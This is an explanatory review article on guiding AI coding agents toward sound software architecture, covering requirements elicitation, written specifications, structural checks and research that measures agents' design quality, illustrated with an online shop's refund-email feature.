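# Guiding coding agents toward good software architecture: requirements, prompts, automatic checks and their limits

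## What good architecture means and where an agent can be steered

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading files, editing code and running commands until it judges the task done. Examples include Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Such tools have spread quickly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

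Software architecture is how a system is divided into parts, what each part owns, and which parts may depend on which. Coding agents now often write programs that do what was asked. Getting them to produce good architecture is a separate problem, because a program can do everything its users want and still have a structure that makes it slow or risky to change.

### The loop and the scaffold

Every coding agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and facts about the machine, such as the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the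 prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds and ends when the model returns a message for the user with no tool call.

The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness and treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. It finds the same seven subsystems in every agent: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context handling, safety controls, sub-agent coordination, and a way for users to add extensions. The smallest agent implements all seven in about 100 lines of Python, while the largest have about a million lines of code.

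How an agent's loop ends matters for architecture. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, classified thirteen open-source scaffolds and found that seven rely mainly on a plain cycle of thought, tool call and observation. That cycle stops when the model signals completion or a budget runs out, and neither condition depends on the structure of the code. Some scaffolds add their own checks. Aider, one of the thirteen, runs the tests and a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code) after the model's edits and returns any failures to the model for repair, up to a fixed number of rounds. The agent can still finish with problems that these checks don't cover.

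Agents also have limited memory. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each session starts with a fresh window, and when a long session fills it, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary that may lose detailed early instructions. An agent that worked out on Monday which part of the system owns the customer records may therefore not know this on Tuesday, unless somebody wrote it down, the agent saved a note, or the code makes it obvious.

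### Parts, ownership and coupling

The classic advice on dividing a system into modules comes from the computer scientist David Parnas. *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016), a commentary on Parnas's paper of the same title, quotes that paper's conclusion that designers should list the difficult decisions and the ones likely to change, then design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. They should not begin with a flowchart and turn each processing step into a module. A later text on the same principle, *Parnas Modular Structure*, applies it to interfaces, the functions and messages a module offers to the rest of the system. An interface should contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change, and each data structure should belong to a single module.

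Coupling is the degree to which one part relies on the details of another. Some coupling is unavoidable, because parts that never interact do not make a system, but a designer can choose which details the parts rely on.

Suppose the backend of an online shop, the program that runs on the server behind the web pages, has four modules: catalogue, orders, payments and notifications. Each module owns its database tables, so only the orders module may read or write the orders table. Modules reach each other only through published interfaces. The shop's owner gives a coding agent one request: "email customers when a refund is paid".

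When a refund goes through, payments calls notifications and passes along the order number. Notifications then needs the customer's email address, which is stored in the orders table. An agent that follows the architecture has notifications call a function in the orders interface, and writes that function first if it does not exist. The shortcut is for notifications to query the orders table directly in SQL, which takes less code and changes fewer files.

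Both versions would pass a behavioural test for this feature that places an order, refunds it, and checks that one email with the right amount goes to the right address. The shop's customers could not tell the versions apart either. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, argues in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* that users can judge a program's external quality, such as its interface and defects, but cannot perceive its internal quality, which includes its architecture.

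### Why the difference stays hidden

Suppose that six months later the shop lets customers correct their email address after ordering, and the orders module moves contact details into a new table. In the sound version, the developer only has to edit one function inside orders. In the shortcut version, the query in notifications still looks for the address in the old column. If that column has been removed, refund emails stop. If it is still there, the query keeps working but the emails go to outdated addresses, which is probably worse. The developer had no reason to look in notifications, because under the shop's rules nothing outside orders touches that table.

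One such shortcut is easy to repair, but the larger worry is that shortcuts accumulate, which researchers call architecture erosion. Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 73 studies in *Understanding software architecture erosion*. They concluded that erosion happens when the architecture as built violates the intended one and has a flawed internal structure, or when the architecture becomes resistant to change. They do not count a rule that developers break temporarily in one or two versions. The intended architecture is the design the team wants now, which may differ from the one it first documented. If the shop's developers decided that notifications may read order data, the query would stop being a violation. Li and colleagues also describe an "incubation period" in which a system performs well although its structure has already eroded.

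Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, trace a case in Django, a widely used web framework. An early patch for duplicate database results added a call to the distinct() function. It passed all the tests, and the project accepted it quickly. Developers later reverted it because it mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years until reviewers weighed three solutions and chose a different fix. Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also used distinct(), and its patch passed the benchmark's tests.

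A test on PostgreSQL would have exposed the fault in Django. Better tests would not help with the shop, though, because the shortcut there behaves correctly on every database until somebody changes the orders table.

### Where guidance can act

If behavioural tests do not distinguish the two versions, something else has to push the agent toward the sound one. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) divides the available controls into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check what it did and help it correct itself.

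Before coding starts, the agent or the project's owner can settle questions that the request leaves open. The agent might ask which module owns the customer's address, or the owner might supply an architecture specification that lists the modules and the calls each may make. Standing rules, such as "only the orders module may touch the orders table", can go in an instruction file, a text file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing forces it to comply.

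Programs can check the architecture while the agent works. A structural test inspects the code and fails if notifications contains a query on the orders table. A hook, a script that the scaffold runs automatically at a fixed point, can run that test after every edit. Any failure message then goes to the model, which can fix the fault in the same session.

Afterwards, a person or a second model can review the change. Teams can also schedule regular clean-ups, in which an agent scans the codebase for drift and proposes repairs.

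Böckeler argues for combining guides with sensors. With sensors alone, the agent keeps repeating the same mistakes, and with guides alone nobody finds out whether the rules worked. Linters and structural tests run in milliseconds to seconds and give the same answer each time, so a team can run them on every change. Review by a model is slower, more expensive and less consistent. Böckeler judges, from professional experience rather than a controlled trial, that linters and structural tests reliably catch duplicate code, excessive complexity and departures from the architecture. Neither kind of sensor reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. Much also depends on the codebase. The shop has clear module boundaries that a rule can refer to. An old system in which every part already reads every table has no such boundaries, although its owners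 probably need the help more.

### How researchers measure design quality

Researchers use four kinds of design measure to find out whether any of this guidance works. The shop's shortcut is a useful test case for each.

**Static code metrics** are numbers computed from code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each extra branch raises it. Coupling metrics often count imports, the statements by which one file loads another. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures for a library that agents wrote, with 71 imports among 64 modules and an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.6, although the worst function scored 47. As the library tripled in size, average complexity stayed flat, but the library's maintainability index, another common metric, fell from 82 to 70. A newer metric, structural erosion, measures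 how much of a codebase's complexity is in its most complex functions.

These metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, but they partly track size. In a comparison of five coding agents, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found the most deeply nested code in Claude Code's contributions, with a median of four levels against three for the other agents, but those contributions were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines. The metrics also don't reflect what a team intended. In the sound version of the shop, notifications imports the orders interface, while in the shortcut it imports nothing from orders, so an import count would rate the shortcut as less coupled.

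**Conformance to stated rules** takes the intended design into account. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, by extracting design constraints from code-review discussions in six open-source projects and linking 1,787 of them to 495 real issues. On the part that draws on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents running on Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on 70% to 77% of issues but satisfied every applicable constraint on only 33% to 43%. On most of the remaining issues, they broke at least one constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to respecting the design. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, none of the seven agent set-ups in the study scored above 0.12.

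The rules themselves are a weak point. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches approved by the projects' own developers did not fully meet the constraints either. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules that developers had written for agents and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written, so a rule may describe the architecture a team hopes for rather than the one it has. Checkers also miss dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a test in which ten conformance tools reported, on average, 77% of the dependencies present. A tool that reads only import statements would miss the shop's shortcut, because a table name inside a database query is not an import.

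**Success of later changes** is the measure closest to the purpose of architecture. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real projects, removed the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human original. An agent then tried to solve the project's next real issue twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent's. Across 1,377 tasks and four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all since overtaken by newer releases), the agents more often did worse on agent code. GLM 4.7 showed the largest drop, from 45.2% of issues solved to 32.0% on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. The pattern had exceptions, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two of the four benchmarks. In 64.3% of the 454 cases where the two runs ended differently,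 the agent solved the issue only when it started from the human code.

Patel and colleagues then found that changes to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted those wins, raising the odds of a win for the human version by a factor of 1.83. Complexity and length metrics for the first piece of work did not predict them. This is evidence against relying on static metrics, though it explains only part of the gap.

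The experiment is a limited test of architecture because the agents filled in functions whose names and inputs were already fixed, which left them little say over how the code was divided into modules. Each chain had only two steps, and an agent always did the follow-on work, so the results do not show how a human developer would have fared. This kind of measurement also depends on which change comes next. The shop's shortcut, for example, causes no extra work if the orders table never changes.

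**Judgement by people or models** can cover things that nobody wrote down as a rule or anticipated as a future change. SWE-Shield uses three language models to judge whether a patch satisfies or violates a constraint. A verdict requires at least two of them to agree, which happened in about 95% of cases. But when two experienced developers examined a sample of 318 patches, they agreed with the models' verdict only 80.8% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and SWE-Shield's conformance scores contain the same error. Human reviewers miss things too. A reviewer who didn't know that the orders module owns its table would see the shop's shortcut as a short, tidy query.

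## Eliciting requirements before any code is written

The request "email customers when a refund is paid" does not specify what should happen if the mail server is down. The program might hold up the refund until the email goes out, let the refund through and retry the email later, or lose the email. Whichever version the agent writes becomes part of the shop's design, and the owner sees it only as a few lines in a long change, if at all.

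Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, call the result "vibe architecting", or architecture that comes from prompts instead of deliberate, recorded design. They surveyed six coding tools and describe five ways design choices get made without deliberation. Different models structure code differently, so picking a model is already a design choice. When an agent splits a job among sub-agents, the split tends to become the module boundaries. Without explicit rules, the agent falls back on whatever was common in its training data. Project templates come with a framework, a database and a login system. The tool's own way of connecting to outside services also shapes how the finished system connects to them. An agent makes all these choices within seconds and doesn't record its reasons, while human teams may take days over them and often write down why.

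Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times from different prompts. A prompt to answer questions from an FAQ produced 141 lines of code in 2 files. A prompt that also required answers in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in 4 files, including a format checker, a retry handler and a fallback. A prompt that listed three tools the chatbot could use produced 827 lines in 6 files and added a database. Konrad and colleagues present this as an illustration, not proof, which is fair because the prompts asked for different features and some extra code was bound to follow. Still, the example shows that one phrase in a request can add a lot of structure to the code.

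The effect of a prompt's wording depends on the architecture being changed. A follow-up, *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), measured eleven structural properties under four sets of instructions and found that prompts changed the structure of one of the two architectures it compared but not the other. Existing code can evidently settle some questions that the request leaves open, so unstated requirements are most dangerous in a new or loosely structured project. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems largely through prompts, found that vague prompts often produced code that was correct locally but structurally incomplete. Developers had to audit and enforce by hand the boundaries that kept clients' data separate.

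### Five questions for the refund email

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask. For the shop, these five questions would each settle a design choice:

| Question | Design choice it settles |
|---|---|
| Which module owns the customer's email address? | Whether notifications asks the orders module for the address each time, or payments passes along a copy that may go out of date |
| What should happen to the refund if the email fails? | Whether payments waits for notifications to finish, or leaves a message in a queue that notifications works through at its own pace |
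| May a customer ever get the same email twice? | Whether notifications keeps its own record of sent emails and checks it before retrying |
| Does "paid" mean that the shop has issued the refund or that the bank has confirmed it? | Whether the refund function triggers the email, or the code that receives the bank's confirmation does |
| Will customers later get texts, or emails about other events? | Whether notifications offers a general function for sending messages, or a narrow one for refunds |

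The questions depend on each other. If the owner doesn't want retries, the question about duplicates matters much less. The agent may be able to answer the first question itself if the code or an instruction file already shows that orders owns the address. But reading the code won't reveal what the owner means by "paid".

### How often agents ask

Coding agents rarely ask clarifying questions unless prompted to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this on 500 real GitHub issues, each of which a language model had reduced to a vague summary. The agent could question a simulated user who had the full issue. When the prompt only mentioned that questions were allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the vague issues and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%. Telling the agent that questions were critical to success cut Sonnet 4's failure rate to 18%. Other models barely responded to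 the wording, or responded badly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 70B, under the strongest encouragement, also asked questions on 93% of the issues that were already complete.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that strong models can usually solve and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. On the software engineering tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 24% to 36% of these problems by asking. They solved 67% to 85% of the tasks when given all the information at the start, but 1% to 9% when they had to decide what to ask.

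Much of that collapse comes from the design of the test. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never pass without the answers, and an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent that closed each gap a third of the time would close all the gaps in a four-gap task about once in 80 attempts. Performance should drop much less when a request is missing only one detail.

### Whether the questions are useful

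An agent that asks about everything is not much better than one that asks nothing, because answering takes too much of the developer's time. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of questions by deleting one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and recording the question that would recover each detail. The missing detail was most often the meaning of a term or the format of the output. Models that reasoned for longer wrote better code but were hardly better at noticing the gaps, and all of them did worse as the number of gaps grew.

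The same group then tried to improve the questions. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four agents on these problems and gave each at most five questions. With a plain prompt, the agents' questions covered on average 19% of the ones that mattered, and 42% of the questions they asked were worth asking. GPT-5.5 was more cautious, at 15% and 59%. CONTRA adds a filter, which works as follows:

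1. The model lists as many candidate questions as it can, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with the required behaviour, and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different outputs.
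5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, and after each answer checks which of the others still need asking.

This raised coverage to 38% and the share of worthwhile questions to 45%. Most of the important questions still went unasked, and the problems were small, self-contained puzzles.

The filter has a more basic flaw for architecture, because it discards questions whose answers don't change the program's behaviour. Suppose the agent considers asking which module owns the customer's address. It writes a program for each answer, runs both, and discards the question because they send the same email to the same address. The filter would keep the question about failed emails, provided that the test inputs include a failure. A team that cares about structure would need a second test, such as whether the two answers put the data or the code in different modules.

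Agents also ask better questions when they read the code first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the project and then asked only about what it couldn't find there, which took about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when the prompt made questions compulsory, asked straight away and needed about six to learn a similar amount, including some about details that were already in the code.

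### How much the answers help, and when

The best current evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent plays the freelancer, and a second model plays the client, answering from a complete list of requirements that the agent can't see. The agent can ask any number of questions before it writes the software, and a task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test.

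Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

Asking for requirements before coding multiplied the success rate roughly eightfold, but it recovered only about 50% to 60% of what complete requirements would have given. Stronger models did better but did not close the gap. GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks after asking, Claude Opus 5 solved 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60%. All nine models in the study stopped asking too early. They could ask any number of questions but fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements.

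Agents didn't always use the answers they got. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should raise an error, but its program converted the malformed input into a valid empty list and continued without raising an error.

The acceptance tests check behaviour, and the agents could organise the code however they liked, so these gains are in functional correctness. SWE-Clar doesn't test whether answers also improve architecture, though that is a reasonable inference for questions like the five above.

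Surprisingly, asking during coding worked less well than asking beforehand, even though the agents had the same opportunity to ask. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up outdated assumptions with new answers as they revised half-finished code. Only the two cheap models took part in this comparison, and stronger ones might cope better. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied long workflows in general in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* and found that the best time to ask depends on what information is missing. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through the work. Clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway, and any question after that left the agent worse off than if it had never asked.

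However, some gaps become visible only once the work is under way. Trinh and colleagues found that, on a set of database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The two findings are compatible if the agent investigates first, then asks questions, then writes code. SWE-Clar also let the agent inspect all the supplied files and code during the questioning phase, but did not let it start building.

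### The interview and the written specification

Li and colleagues' prompt for the questioning phase is a good template for an interview. It tells the agent to look through the existing code and attachments first, and to treat the code's current behavior as evidence, not proof, of what the client wants. The agent should raise one decision at a time, offer reasonable options, and let each answer shape the next question. The prompt warns against opening with a generic questionnaire. Before ending the interview, the agent should know what it has to deliver, how other software will call the deliverable, what the inputs and outputs are, and how the client will judge the result.

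The answers then need to go into a file, because a later session won't include the conversation. There is also some evidence that models do better with a finished document than with a transcript. In the ClarifyCodeBench experiments, models that received all the right questions and answers as a dialogue still scored slightly below models that had the full requirement from the beginning.

For the shop, one entry in such a specification might read:

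- **Requirement:** when the bank confirms a refund, the customer gets one email stating the amount.
- **Decision:** payments puts a message in a queue, and notifications sends the email and retries if it fails.
- **Rejected alternative:** payments calls notifications directly. A mail failure would then hold up the refund.
- **Open:** whether a partial refund gets its own email. The owner has to decide.

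The last two lines follow an industrial workflow described by Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) in *A-SAW*, where an agent drafts architecture documents from a company's repository. The template requires every design decision to name at least one rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it. The agent must mark any gap rather than fill it with something plausible, and a person must approve each draft. When the agent regenerated 13 documents that people had written, scores for completeness, consistency and similar qualities rose by a median of 19 points. The new templates and richer source material contributed to this improvement, as did the agent.

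Those scores do not measure whether the design is good. Klatt and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, and 11 would not accept output that no human had reviewed. One warned that polished documents may tempt people to skip the review, which is a risk for any written specification. An owner who skims the entry above may approve the queue without noticing that someone will have to operate it.

### Developing in stages

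Spec-driven development extends the interview into a fixed sequence of documents. The best-known toolkit is GitHub's *Spec Kit*, which works with several coding agents. Each stage produces a text file that feeds the next one. According to the README for GitHub's Spec Kit, a developer first writes down the project's principles, once per project, and then works through four steps for each piece of work:

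1. **Specify.** The developer describes what to build and why users need it. For the shop, this file says that customers get an email about their refund and doesn't mention queues.
2. **Plan.** The agent proposes a technical implementation with the chosen technologies. Here the queue appears, along with the call from notifications to the orders interface.
3. **Tasks.** The agent breaks the plan into a list of small jobs.
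4. **Implement.** The agent works through the list.

An older copy of the same README lists two optional commands. One looks for underspecified areas, and GitHub recommends running it before the plan, when an answer can still change the design with little rework. The other checks that the files agree and that nothing has been left out. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has a similar sequence of requirements, design and tasks. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes this sequence as a way to make the model's assumptions visible before it writes code.

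This visibility is the main argument for working in stages. The shop owner can read "payments waits for the email to go out" in a one-page plan and object, which is much easier than spotting the same decision in 40 changed files. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) adds that the specification should keep changing with the project. When something doesn't make sense, the developer goes back and corrects the specification first.

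A sequence of documents does not improve code by itself. In a controlled study, *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) set up a waterfall process, an older method in which each stage finishes before the next begins. One agent wrote a requirements document, a second turned it into a design, a third wrote the code and a fourth tested it. They compared this with asking the model directly for the code, on 100 tasks that each called for a single Python class. The share of classes that passed all their tests fell from 35% to 21% for GPT-4o mini and from 46% to 32% for DeepSeek-V3. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it barely changed, from 21% to 22%. The study's headline figures of −37.8%, −39.8% and +9.5% are relative changes, averaged over four versions of the process.

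Removing the requirements or design stage made little difference to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, at 29%, without the design stage. The full process made all three models' code more consistent in style, but it also increased the number of problems that Shafin and colleagues count under adaptability. Adaptability covers how easily code can evolve and is the quality closest to architecture.

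These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks left very little for the extra stages to add. Every task already came with the class's methods, their inputs and outputs, and examples, and there was no client to ask, so the requirements agent could only rephrase a complete description. The coding agent then worked from the design document instead of the original task, so it could not recover anything lost in the rephrasing. That probably explains part of the damage, although the study did not test it separately. With Spec Kit and Kiro too, extra stages are worth adding when the request has real gaps and somebody is available to fill them, and the coding agent should see the original request alongside the plan.

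### Rules that emerge when an expert rejects a patch

Even a good interview will miss some requirements. In the real client conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, and people think of some rules only when they see a program break them.

Suppose the refund email works, but somebody from customer support rejects it because the recipient of a gift returned it and got an email stating its price. Nobody had said that refund emails for gifts go to the buyer. An agent that sees only the failing case might add a special check for this order, or make notifications look up who paid. Either patch fixes the case but doesn't record the rule, so the next agent to change the code can make the same mistake.

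Castle and Rubeck propose a record for such cases, which they call an accepted counterexample. It contains the input, the correct output, the tempting wrong output, the rule that separates the two, who approved it, and the change it caused in the specification. Their specification is a "sketch", a partial description of the rules that starts out incomplete and grows. For the gift, the process would run like this:

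1. A reviewer compares the wrong email with the sketch. If the sketch already had a rule about gifts, the code would simply be wrong, and the agent would repair it without touching the rules.
2. Here the sketch has no such rule, so the reviewer proposes one: the orders module decides who hears about a refund, and for gifts that is the buyer.
3. An authorised person approves or rejects the proposal. The agent may draft the wording but has no power to change policy.
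4. The agent adds the general rule to the sketch and repairs the code. It sees only this one failure and not the whole archive, which discourages it from memorising cases.
5. A program replays the new case and a selected set of old ones and compares the results with the approved outputs. A person or a capable model separately checks the outputs against the sketch.

Occasionally, the team throws the code away and has the agent rebuild it from the sketch and the project's existing conventions. If the rebuilt program lacks the gift rule, the sketch did not record that rule properly.

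The method came out of a company deployment, but the public evidence is one small run on an invented application with GPT-5.4-mini. Of 14 prepared cases, 8 exposed a missing or mistaken rule. Castle and Rubeck then tested three versions of the program on 21 cases the agent had never seen. The version built by replaying all the raw examples passed 14, the version that evolved along the way passed 16, and the version rebuilt from the finished sketch passed 17. A difference of three cases, from one model and one ordering of the examples, could easily be chance.

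The method also depends on somebody noticing a wrong output, as with the gift email. If the notifications code queries the orders table directly, the output is correct at least until the table changes, so a customer support expert would never reject it. The agent has to get rules against such queries another way, and the most direct is for the people who know the architecture to write them down.

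## Giving the agent a written architecture

The simplest way to stop an agent from querying the orders table is to tell it not to before it starts. An architecture specification contains such instructions for a whole build, and the agent reads it alongside the requirements.

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) builds up a written architecture in five layers, using a small program for lending library books as the example. The top layer names the components and says which of them may change which data. The second describes the data and the conditions that must always hold, such as that available copies plus lent copies equal the copies the library owns. The other three layers describe the order of steps when a component handles a request, the layout of the files, and the functions in each file with their inputs, outputs and errors. Many teams also record why they chose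 a design, often in short notes called architecture decision records.

### One rule in three formats

Take the shop's rule that notifications must ask the orders module for the customer's address. In prose, it might read:

> The notifications module sends all messages to customers. When it needs an email address, it calls the orders module, which owns that information. Modules should not read each other's tables.

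The same rule can be a diagram with numbered constraints. This one uses Mermaid, a text notation that tools turn into pictures:

```
graph LR
  payments -->|refund confirmed| queue
  queue --> notifications
  notifications -->|getContactEmail| orders
  orders --> table[(orders table)]

C1. Only orders may read or write the orders table.
C2. Notifications may use orders only through its interface.
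```

The third format is a typed interface with an import rule. The interface is real TypeScript, a language in which the programmer declares what kind of value each function takes and returns:

```
// orders/interface.ts
export interface Orders {
  getContactEmail(orderId: string): Promise<string>;
}

Rule: files in notifications/ may import only
      orders/interface.ts from orders/
```

The prose version leaves the agent to decide what "asks" means. The diagram names the function but not its inputs or result. The typed interface specifies all of this, and the compiler will reject a call that passes the wrong kind of value. But the interface's import rule, like the import checkers described earlier, misses a query that names the orders table. Constraint C1 covers that case, so a team would want both the interface and the constraint.

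### Ninety builds of the same system

An experiment published in August 2026 tested how much the format matters. The researchers designed one backend in TypeScript with about seven components and 25 routes, the addresses other programs use to call it. Each component was to own its data and communicate with the others through an event bus, a shared channel where one component posts a notice that something has happened and others react.

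The researchers described this design in five ways and checked that all five carried the same information. The descriptions were plain prose; a Mermaid diagram with constraints and decision records; TypeScript contracts with import rules; OpenAPI, a standard notation for routes, combined with the diagram and constraints; and C4, a notation that describes a system at several levels of detail. Six models each built the system three times from each description, for a total of 90 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every result from 1 to 10 on adherence to the architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the constraints. The table gives the average of those four scores.

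| Format | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 6.08 | 5.58 | 5.75 | 5.83 |
| Diagram and constraints | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 | 6.42 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 6.83 | 7.25 | 6.50 | 6.92 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.75 | 6.42 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| TypeScript contracts | 8.42 | 7.50 | 6.83 | 7.08 | 6.67 | 4.50 |
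| Best minus worst | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.08 | 2.42 |

The researchers conclude that format barely matters for strong models but matters a lot for weaker ones, and that formats close to code are the safest choice. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The largest spread across formats, 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arises because TypeScript contracts produced the worst score in the experiment. Without that score, the spread would be 1.09. The pattern is clearer when prose is compared with each model's best format. Sonnet and GPT-5 gained less than 0.2 points from structure, while the other four models gained between 0.8 and 1.7.

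Even so, three runs per cell is very few. Sonnet's three runs from the diagram scored 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25, a range of more than two points, and Haiku's scores varied about as much. With that much variation, the highest and lowest of five three-run averages would typically differ by about one point even if the format had no effect. Four of the six spreads are about that size or smaller, and Sonnet's spread of 0.17 is partly luck. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the result exploratory.

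Sonnet also used more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) when the specification had more structure. It averaged about 1,060,000 tokens per run from the diagram and 433,000 from prose, and scored 0.08 points higher from the diagram. In some of the diagram runs, it had working code early and then kept rewriting files to match the specification more closely.

### Routes covered and programs never run

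A program, rather than the judge, counted how many of the 25 routes each backend implemented. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of them when given prose, the diagram or OpenAPI, 67% when given C4, and 100% when given TypeScript contracts. Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-5 implemented every route with every format.

The scores of 33% for prose and 100% for the contract are each averaged over only three runs. Scores of one third, two thirds and 100% look a lot like the results of runs that each covered every route or none. If so, the prose runs succeeded once in three attempts and the contract runs three times in three, which could easily be chance. The researchers argue that the jump needs no statistical test because the program counts every route, but the runs are still a sample. It is still plausible, as they suggest, that a typed interface helps a weak model by giving it a checklist of functions to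 write, while a diagram has to be translated into code first.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped early, after about 12 turns on average, and never ran the demonstration program that would have shown whether its backend worked. Sonnet ran its demonstration in every trial, Haiku in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, GPT-5 mini in 40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. The researchers treat this rate as a good indicator of quality, but it matches the scores only loosely. Haiku ran its demonstration more often than GPT-5 but scored lower, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite never running its own. Haiku spent much of its effort in a repair loop, where fixing one compiler error caused another. It used more tokens than Sonnet and scored almost two points lower.

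For a team, the more useful lesson is probably that an agent's message saying it has finished is not evidence that anyone has run the program. A sensible scaffold runs the program regardless of which model wrote it.

### How far to trust the judge

Most of these findings depend on Sonnet's scores, so the researchers compared those scores with a compliance percentage calculated automatically from the presence of the specified components, their communication, the constraints, the routes, data ownership and the file layout. Sonnet's scores for adherence to the architecture correlated with that percentage at only 0.15, as did those of GPT-5 when it was the judge. Correlations were much higher between the judges' completeness scores and the share of routes covered, at 0.63 for Sonnet and 0.85 for GPT-5.

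A low correlation does not show whether the program or Sonnet is wrong. In 11 of the 90 runs, the program found no forbidden imports but Sonnet scored constraint compliance at 5 or lower. Sonnet had detected violations that do not appear in the imports, such as a router that coordinated several services itself, or components that received each other as arguments and so bypassed the event bus. In another run, Sonnet gave a perfect 10 although the program had found an import across a service boundary. The most extreme disagreement was for Gemini 2.5 Pro with TypeScript contracts, where the program measured 100% compliance and Sonnet gave 4.50.

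As a second check, the researchers had GPT-5 rescore 30 of the runs. The two models' overall scores correlated at 0.47, and their constraint compliance scores at only 0.37. Two of GPT-5's 30 answers were unreadable, and the averages suggest that the researchers counted them as zeros, which would make the agreement look worse than it was.

The researchers also looked for signs that Sonnet favoured models from its own company. They concluded that there were none, because GPT-5 scored every company's code higher than Sonnet did. That reasoning is weak because the gap was smallest for Anthropic's models. GPT-5 scored them 0.67 points higher than Sonnet did, compared with 1.00 higher for OpenAI's and 1.08 higher for Google's. A mild preference by Sonnet for Anthropic's code would produce this pattern, though with 8 to 10 runs per company it could also be noise.

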